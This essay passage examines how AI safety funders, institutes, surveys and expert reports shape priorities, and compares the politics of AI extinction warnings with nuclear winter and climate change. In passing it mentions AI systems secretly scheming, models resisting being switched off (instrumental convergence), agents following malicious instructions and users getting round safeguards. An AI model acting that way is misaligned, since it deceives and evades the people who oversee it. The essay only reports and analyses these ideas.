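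By the same reasoning, AI safety should become a lower priority as its funding grows, unless something else changes. Coefficient Giving argues that two things have changed. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they expect new donors soon and want organisations ready to use the money well. They also say there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

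A few people use these criteria to decide on grants. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from the person who investigated it and one other person. Twelve days after its first conversation about an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, the funder approved $10 million for it. The funder also urges grantees it trusts to ask for more money. Moving this quickly is sensible if catastrophe may be only a few years away, but it leaves little time for anyone to object.

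SFF divides its decisions among more people. Its evaluators, called recommenders, judge how much good each extra dollar would do if given to each applicant. Suppose one recommender values project A's first, second and third $100,000 at 10, 6 and 2, and project B's at 8, 5 and 1. With $300,000 to spend, the software picks the three most valuable slices (10, 8 and 6), so A gets $200,000 and B gets $100,000. Tallinn likewise states how much he values letting each recommender direct more of his money, and he can adjust the results at the end.

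In 2025 SFF had six recommenders on its main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. It expected the two smaller tracks to recommend $2–4 million each, but the freedom track ended up with $13.99 million and the fairness track with $1.8 million. Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation, got $1,002,000 from the freedom track, $12,000 from the main track and nothing from the fairness track. Part of such a gap arises because a track has less reason to fund a group whose needs another track has already met. Still, an applicant's funding can depend heavily on who the recommenders are.

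The fairness track is the closest the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes to funding AI ethics. For example, its recommenders supplied all $170,000 for a responsible AI lab at Cornell University. The full list of grantees leans towards groups that warn of catastrophe or want rules to prevent it, including Encode, the AI Policy Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which received the largest sum, just over $2 million. For 2026, SFF added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It quotes the 2023 extinction statement to support the self-enhancement round, arguing that smarter humans might keep pace with AI.

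Grants are only part of how a field comes to share priorities. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an *epistemic community*, a group with common values and methods of producing knowledge, and study four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In the introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on those forums. Nobody has to tell this student what to think about, because the reading, friends and job offers all favour the same priorities.

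In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which spent Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI. The offer made the fund more open to challenge than most institutions, but the fund had still chosen the questions and would have judged the answers. It collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange before it could pay out.

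### How closed is the field?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which funders, researchers and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often work in the same buildings, share houses and date each other. METR, which evaluates frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving. Many researchers publish on the forum LessWrong or as preprints because journals are too slow for them.

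Such closeness can decide which research is fashionable. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in the older field of natural language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering their methods. Another group of critics compared work on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with experiments fifty years ago that seemed to show apes using language. They argued that researchers in both cases were too ready to see the result they expected.

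Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so this donor pays for some criticism of its own community. Members of that community also disagree with one another. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to standard views than expected, including to the idea that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but it suggests that members are united more by their interest in AI safety than by shared conclusions.

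*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a remedy for the reliance on trust and reputation that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Researchers would have to share their materials and document how they tried to disprove their own results, so that outsiders could check claims without knowing the people who made them. This would help with checking experiments, but much less with judging which experiments are worth funding.

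### Does the method decide the ranking in advance?

In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch published a broader objection, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that effective altruists and longtermists rely on an expected-value calculation that can give only one answer once it includes future generations. They add that the calculation cannot account for rights and dignity, so it favours one moral theory while appearing neutral. They also object that its probabilities come from asking people's opinions about something that has never happened.

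Loi and colleagues also think the method favours risks with short, simple chains of causes. An AI system that escapes control is easy to model. But human rights abuses might also weaken a democracy, which might then fail to cooperate with others and so be unable to deal with a threat to survival. They call this path comparably plausible and say it gets far less attention. They admit that research is needed to show the bias exists.

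The funders' own reasoning answers some of this. Coefficient Giving argues for speed because the technology may arrive soon. It doesn't mention distant generations, and it says most of the work is worth doing even if the technology arrives later. Its other giving is better evidence that it isn't following the calculation that Loi and colleagues describe. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announces that Coefficient Giving will give $4.5 billion to global health programmes between 2026 and 2028, including $2 billion for an expanded effort against malaria. In 2026 it is committing about $1 billion to those programmes, roughly as much as to AI safety. A donor who followed that calculation wouldn't spend this money on global health.

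The complaint that longtermists choose risks that don't threaten business is too strong for Jaan Tallinn, who wants liability laws and speed limits. But the criticism that they neglect messy political causes still holds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set up its freedom track to look at concentrations of power, yet the two largest sums its recommenders chose went to organisations that aren't the sort of groups that defend courts and newspapers: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and Principles of Intelligence.

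The White House has attacked effective altruism from the other direction. Olson reports that a former official circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei weighed the death of an adult against that of an infant. People who decide between health programmes have to make such comparisons.

### Two institutes with new names

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 with a broad remit. According to its founding document, it planned to evaluate capabilities that could help attackers, the security of AI systems, loss of control, and effects on society, including biased outputs and discrimination. In early 2024 it still highlighted bias in image generators, citing research in which a request for "a poor white person" produced mostly non-white faces.

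On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, ministers renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work alongside the Home Office.

The institute's technical work changed less than its name. Its first published tests, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, AI agents that act by themselves, and how easily users could get round a model's safeguards. Its research agenda, published a year later, kept all of these and added crime. It also kept some social questions, such as whether chatbots can change people's political opinions.

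The institute expanded its work on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI later added to the fund. A separate nonprofit administers OpenAI's grant, which helps avoid a conflict of interest because the institute tests OpenAI's models.

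The American institute began in the same month as the British one, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to lead the institute's safety work. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Few people doubted his expertise, since he had helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots with human feedback. He had said publicly that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of AI taking over, with many or most humans dead.

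The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, confirmed Christiano's appointment in April. The report of a staff revolt rested on two anonymous sources, and no public wave of resignations followed. The staff's worry was still reasonable, because a standards agency depends on companies and scientists believing it is neutral, and Transformer notes that Christiano was married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. But the work the institute published while he was there looks fairly ordinary. With its British counterpart, it tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological knowledge, hacking, software skills and weak safeguards, none of which requires a belief that AI could cause human extinction.

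In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models by voluntary agreement, but its remit now refers to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models and resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad.

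The centre's priorities changed along with its language. One of its first big publications under its new name, in autumn 2025, examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found them worse and less secure than American ones, and counted how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. Agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American models tested. These findings are useful, and they are also the sort that a government competing with China would like to publish. Wired had reported that March that new instructions to the institute's outside partners dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

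Britain and the United States both dropped bias against minorities as a priority for their AI institutes, but continued research on weapons and hacking. Warnings of extinction can't easily explain the change, because both governments dropped the word "safety" at the same time. The British government wanted growth and better relations with Washington, and the American government disliked the subject of bias. A critic could answer that bias was easy to drop because institutes founded on a fear of catastrophe had always treated it as an extra. I think that's partly right, at least for Britain.

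Neither government spends much compared with private donors. The British institute has reported funding of £66 million a year, and Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is more than those two sums combined. It went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist.

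### Asking the researchers

Ministers and donors who want a probability of catastrophe usually turn to surveys. The best known is from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents put the chance of extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or more, the result that made headlines.

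The survey's write-up by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how much wording matters. They gave different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups.

| Respondents estimated the chance that | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |

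These answers can't all be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Describing a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The forecasts of progress are also inconsistent. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but even odds that every occupation could be automated only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet the median answers are 69 years apart.

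Several researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day surpass humans at everything. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions never specified how extinction would happen. This is a fair criticism, though the table suggests that naming a mechanism might have raised the estimates.

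Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on ethics and fairness. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she did. About 20,000 people were invited, and only about 14% replied. If half of those who replied gave 5% or more, they made up about 7% of everyone invited. The share among all 20,000 could in principle be anywhere from 7% to 93%, depending on what the others think. Neither extreme is at all likely, but the headline figure describes only the people who answered.

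Critics also pointed out that some of the survey's funding came from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied. The funding is a reason to read the questions carefully, but readers who have done so learn nothing more from knowing who paid. A sceptical donor could easily fund a survey with different wording.

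Dietterich's strongest point was that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis. A smaller survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, published in 2025, supports this. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the general idea behind Bostrom's paper clips that machines with very different goals would all tend to resist being switched off. People can build models without having thought about this, so a figure from "AI experts" may include many guesses.

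The AI Impacts survey also includes a ranking of dangers, which got much less publicity. When asked about a list of scenarios, 86% of respondents thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. This was the highest share for any scenario, so a journalist could have reported that AI researchers worry most about deepfakes. Manipulation of public opinion came next, at 79%, followed by dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using it to control people, both at 73%.

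### A report that declines to rank

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, brought together 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio. Unlike a survey, it gave no average probability, and it recommended no policies. A panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD commented on drafts, but the writers kept control of the content. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered only general-purpose AI and sorted its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole.

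Where experts disagreed, the writers described the disagreement. They said that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause loss of control. Some experts, they reported, considered it implausible in the next several years, others thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought its severity justified attention. This is more honest than a median, which would hide the separate schools of thought. But the writers didn't count how many experts held each view, so a minister can't tell whether a position belongs to half the field or to a handful of people.

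Even a report that doesn't rank risks has to select which ones get their own section. The 2025 edition gave a section each to 13 risks. The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems and had eight. Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research lost their own sections. Loss of control kept its section, and human autonomy gained one.

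The donors' criterion of neglectedness could justify the narrower scope, because other bodies study discrimination and few study AI systems that escape control. The United States had backed the first edition, but TIME reported that it declined to back the narrower second one.

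## Can experts warn of catastrophe without becoming a party to the dispute?

The International AI Safety Report recommended no policies, but this did not keep it out of politics. Scientists who warned about nuclear winter and climate change had similar trouble decades earlier. Sagan, the best-known of the nuclear winter scientists, openly attached a political demand to his findings. Many climate scientists were more careful, but Americans still divided over their findings.

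### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block much of the sun's light. Five American researchers then worked out how cold the ground would get. One of them was Carl Sagan, an astronomer millions knew from television. In their main scenario the superpowers exploded 5,000 megatons of weapons, and about a month later the temperature on land was −20°C. It stayed below normal for 300 days, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024).

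The public heard about this before most scientists could check it. On 30 October 1983 Sagan announced the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million. A conference of about 600 people opened in Washington the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. The journal *Science* did not publish the full paper until 23 December. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* calls the popular press a "very unorthodox medium" for such news. But the results had already received some scrutiny, because Sagan's group had presented them in detail to almost 100 scientists that April.

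Sagan also combined the science with a demand for arms cuts. His *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), already argued that the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence could need. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983), published in *Foreign Affairs*, called for cutting the world's arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic disaster. Sagan put that threshold at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so even the higher figure meant eliminating almost nine in ten. He called the need for these cuts an "apparently inescapable conclusion", having begun the article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than other claims.

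Disarmament campaigners were delighted with the study. Many people dismissed it as activist rhetoric, although Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* had quoted one of the campaigners' leaders, Randall Kehler, as saying that nobody could write it off as "the rhetoric of antinuke activists".

Some of the scientific criticism was fair. The nuclear winter model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and dealt crudely with the rain that would wash out smoke. Brian Martin, who studied the dispute in 1988 using the sociology of science, showed how other choices pushed the results towards the worst case. In one scenario, 100 megatons were enough to cause a nuclear winter, but only if 1,000 bombs hit cities of just the right size. A companion paper by biologists raised the possibility of human extinction without explaining how everyone would die. Martin gave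 Tasmania as an example of a place where people might survive, because it has hydroelectric power, many sheep and a small population.

The threshold was also one of the weaker results. Sagan's demand depended on a sharp threshold, but later researchers qualified or dropped the idea.

Martin found the critics selective too. Most attacked other people's models without building their own, and some compared the smoke to volcanic dust, which absorbs sunlight differently. He thought the two sides disagreed largely about what needed proving. Those who warned wanted to show that the worst case was possible, while their critics wanted to know what was most likely. People arguing about AI extinction often talk past each other in the same way, because "it could happen" and "it probably won't" can both be true.

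The argument became personal. The physicist Edward Teller, who worked at a nuclear weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer", although Teller argued only that nuclear winter was uncertain. Russell Seitz, a Harvard researcher, accused the nuclear winter scientists of bending science to politics. One of them replied that Seitz was really a stock investment consultant. Martin found that description inaccurate, and it did not address Seitz's accusation.

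The American and Soviet governments both used the theory of nuclear winter to support policies they already favoured. President Reagan called it "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive (2022), and used it to justify his missile defence programme. Soviet officials used it to argue that Washington should accept their arms control proposals. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the theory strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which was already the aim of its deterrence policy.

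### What later models found

Better computers have not settled the question. The table summarises results that Scouras and colleagues collected.

| Study | War modelled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan's group, 1983 | United States and Soviet Union | Land at about −20°C after a month |
| Improved models, early 1990s | United States and Soviet Union | Land 10–20°C colder |
| University and civilian scientists, 2007 | India and Pakistan | World 1.25°C colder for years, 10% less rain and snow |
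| The same scientists, 2007 | As large as a US–Soviet war | World 7–8°C colder for years, 45% less rain and snow |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2018 | India and Pakistan | Modest changes for a few years, no nuclear winter |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2020 | India and Pakistan | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter than in an earlier university-led study |

The recent studies disagree mainly about how much would burn and whether the fires would merge into firestorms, which carry smoke high enough to stay up for years. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to question it. Livermore's result fits this pattern only loosely, since its researchers found more cooling than those at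 Los Alamos.

Scouras and colleagues think Washington lost interest in the findings mainly because the Cold War ended, but that the mixture of science and politics gave some officials a ready excuse to ignore them. A quieter release might have done no better. When scientists warned in the 1970s that a nuclear war could badly damage the ozone layer, they ran no big media campaign, and Martin notes that the press paid comparatively little attention.

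### Climate change and the two parties

Climate scientists had much stronger evidence than Sagan, but Americans still split along party lines. In 1997, when the polling firm Gallup asked Americans whether the effects of global warming had already begun, about half of each party's supporters said yes. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said yes, but only about two fifths of Republicans did. By 2018, it was roughly four fifths of Democrats and a third of Republicans, a gap of nearly fifty points.

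Democrats moved further than Republicans, as liberals later did on AI. Some of the Democrats' change may reflect the warming during those two decades.

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analysed ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among Democrats, people with more education were more likely to accept climate science and to worry about global warming. Among Republicans, this effect was weaker or reversed. If ignorance were the main cause of the gap between the parties, education should have narrowed it.

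The gap has several possible explanations, and more than one may be right. Fossil fuel companies and their allies cast doubt on climate science, as tobacco companies had done with research on smoking. Leaders of the two parties sent their supporters opposite signals, and the most famous campaigner for action, Al Gore, was a former Democratic vice president.

People may also doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay had Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement about rising temperatures along with a proposed policy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the statement when the policy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to whether Democrats accepted it. Scouras and colleagues describe a similar reaction in the 1980s, when some people embraced doubts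 about Sagan's science because they disliked his proposals.

### How far the comparisons go

The risk of extinction from AI resembles nuclear winter in that nobody can safely test the whole chain of events, although people can experiment on existing AI systems and nobody can burn cities to study the smoke. It also resembles climate change, because the obvious remedies would restrict a rich industry and many Republicans dislike regulation.

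Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, while AI researchers are divided about the risk of extinction from AI. The basic physics of warming is also simple enough to demonstrate in a laboratory, but no comparable theory predicts what a machine much smarter than people would do. A journalist can therefore report a scientific consensus on climate change, but has to report a disagreement on AI.

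AI warnings also differ in who gives them. Some of the leading sceptics of nuclear winter came from weapons laboratories, and oil companies funded doubt about climate change, but some AI developers issue the warnings themselves. Critics can therefore accuse them of using the warnings as marketing, a charge nobody could make against Sagan, who didn't sell weapons. Politicians who distrust scientists and those who distrust technology companies can now both find a reason to dismiss the same warning.

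The split over AI may also be developing faster. The gap between liberals and conservatives on YouGov's question about AI ending humanity shifted by 20 points in three years, although YouGov's question and groups differ from Gallup's.

### Six ways to limit the damage

The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) anticipated some of this in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warning that opinions about extinction might become tied to political ideologies, as opinions about climate change had. They listed other ways discussion could deteriorate, including too many false alarms and an association with science fiction. They had chosen to write about extinction partly because they thought nearly everyone could agree that humanity should survive.

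Critch and Krueger proposed tracking whether AI researchers feel able to say honestly what they think, and whether the public and the experts agree about the risk. This might reveal trouble early and would cost little, but they offered no test of it, and tracking the problem would not solve it. Honesty can also cause alarm. A researcher who sincerely puts the chance of extinction above 10%, as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger does, will sound alarmist for saying so. Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists may have understated the risks to avoid seeming alarmist.

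Seth Baum explains in his institute's *October Newsletter* that false beliefs are hard to correct, so it is better to stop them from spreading. To deal with bad information, he has also suggested that honest sceptics turn down invitations if others would use their remarks as a political tool, that campaigners approach AI companies before the companies settle on a strategy, and that researchers try to build a scientific consensus and publicise it.

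Bolsen and Druckman's experiments on fracking and carbon nanotubes give some support to the emphasis on prevention, since a warning in advance worked better than a correction afterwards. But someone has to decide what counts as misinformation, which is hard when the experts disagree. A careful sceptic who turns down an invitation may also be replaced by a careless one. And a push for consensus can become a contest, as when Sagan collected endorsements from eminent scientists and Seitz responded with doubtful quotations from others.

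Bristow and colleagues want to stop people from sorting themselves into two camps, AI ethics and AI safety. They argue that when opinions come in fixed sets, people judge a claim by who makes it. They recommend becoming a "surprising validator", someone who publicly agrees with the other side or criticises their own. For example, an ethics researcher might say that recent progress in AI is real, or a safety researcher might rebuke colleagues who dismiss discrimination. Bristow and colleagues also want researchers to test contested claims. Häggström describes a preliminary experiment of that kind, in which people who first read about AI safety were more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics.

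Bristow and colleagues give examples of these remedies but no trials showing that they reduce hostility. A validator also risks losing friends. Bristow and colleagues withheld some references, and the names of people who had helped them, because the topic was so sensitive. There is also a risk of false balance. Häggström, who sympathises with the safety side, expected each camp to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that the demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

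A Republican who says that climate change is real, or that AI needs rules, is a surprising validator in party politics. In *Correcting Misinformation About Climate Change*, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) found that Republicans who spoke against their party's apparent interest were the most persuasive sources of a correction. AI has such messengers too, including the more than sixty Trump allies who asked for testing before release. They could be useful, since Engagious found that warnings from technology executives left conservatives unconvinced.

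One drawback of relying on such messengers is that a politician who contradicts a party leader can lose a primary. Most of the Republicans Public First supported lost. Another drawback is that messengers adapt the message to their audience. A conservative who presents AI safety as a way to beat China may win over people who would reject an international treaty, but those people will then have little reason to support one.

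### Panels and assemblies

Governments often respond to disputes like these by appointing a panel of experts from rival institutions, hoping that by working under published rules they will produce an account no side can easily dismiss. Congress ordered such a study of nuclear winter in a defence law for 2021, and the National Academies published it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee had access to classified information for part of its work. It did no modelling of its own and did not connect particular wars to particular outcomes. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosion to the effects on society.

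This is probably accurate, and it offended few people, but it came more than four years after Congress asked and gave officials little to act on. AI has changed so much in the last four years that a panel working at this pace would mostly describe systems no longer in use.

The most important real-world test of expert panels is the IPCC, which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. The party gap widened as it published its assessments, so a respected panel clearly does not stop voters from dividing along party lines. But the gap might have been wider without the IPCC, and governments have relied on its work in negotiations.

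Panels can also confuse neutrality with caution. Ross describes a Los Alamos scientist who told the National Academies committee that researchers needed to be "very even handed" about nuclear winter because of what it implied for national security. Ross objects that preferring a moderate estimate, whatever the evidence shows, is itself a bias. He is right about that, but he is too quick to attribute the weapons scientists' conclusions to their employers' interests. Their estimates could be correct whatever those interests were.

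Citizens' assemblies instead ask randomly chosen members of the public to question experts with opposing views and make recommendations. Members do not stand for election, so they can change their minds without losing votes. In the best-known American test, James Fishkin and colleagues gathered about 500 voters for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss subjects such as immigration and health care (*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, 2021). Compared with similar people who stayed at home, Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided the parties most.

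AI extinction was not on that agenda, and the method changed the minds only of the people in the room, not of some 250 million other adults. It also matters who chooses the question. Bristow and colleagues list several experiments in public involvement in AI, including a grant programme that OpenAI funded and a forum that Meta organised. An assembly that depends on a company's money may never discuss whether the company should build its product at all.

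### The case for arguing about it

Most of these proposals assume that politics corrupts expert advice. Ross thinks this is a mistake because, much as Wiesner argued, no measurement can determine how a society should manage a danger. According to Sagan's science, for example, a large war could wreck the climate. To demand deep cuts in the arsenals, he also had to assume that nobody could trust leaders and machines with such weapons for ever. Defenders of the existing policy assumed that leaders would remain as careful as they had been since 1945, and climate models could not show which assumption was right.

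Two people can agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, understand what that means, and still disagree about policy. One may want to stop development, while the other may think that a dictatorship will build the technology if a democracy does not, or that faster medical research is worth the risk.

The people who would suffer also often have no say in the decisions. A large international review in the 1980s concluded that more people might die in countries outside a nuclear war than in the countries fighting it, mostly from hunger. Farmers in Africa therefore had a large stake in deterrence policy, which they had no part in making. An AI catastrophe would also fall on people who own no shares in AI companies and cannot vote in American elections. Delaying AI harms people too, such as a patient who dies before it helps to find a cure. These interests conflict, and asking everyone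 to leave the matter to neutral experts mostly helps whoever is already making the decisions.

Claims of neutrality can hide such choices. The organisers of the 1983 Washington conference ruled that speakers would discuss science, not policy. When the campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a country that launched a successful first strike would be killing itself, Sagan replied that this was a policy matter. After Nader rephrased the question, Sagan said that "Nation A" would have "committed suicide" by attacking "Nation B". Martin compares this to scientists who lead people far down a road the scientists have chosen, then refuse to go further because that would be policy. Deciding whether an AI risk report should emphasise the most likely outcome or the worst case is a similar choice.

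This argument has a limit, because how much sunlight smoke blocks does not depend on anybody's values. If officials treat every estimate as a political opinion, they can pick whichever one is most convenient. Experts can reduce that danger by stating their estimate separately from their demand and by discussing several remedies, including some they dislike. Campbell and Kay's experiment suggests that this would make the estimate easier for opponents to accept, though this approach would probably attract less attention than Sagan did. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10%, then add that she favours a pause because she thinks safety is worth ten years of slower progress. She would have taken a side, but a listener could reject the pause and still take her estimate seriously.
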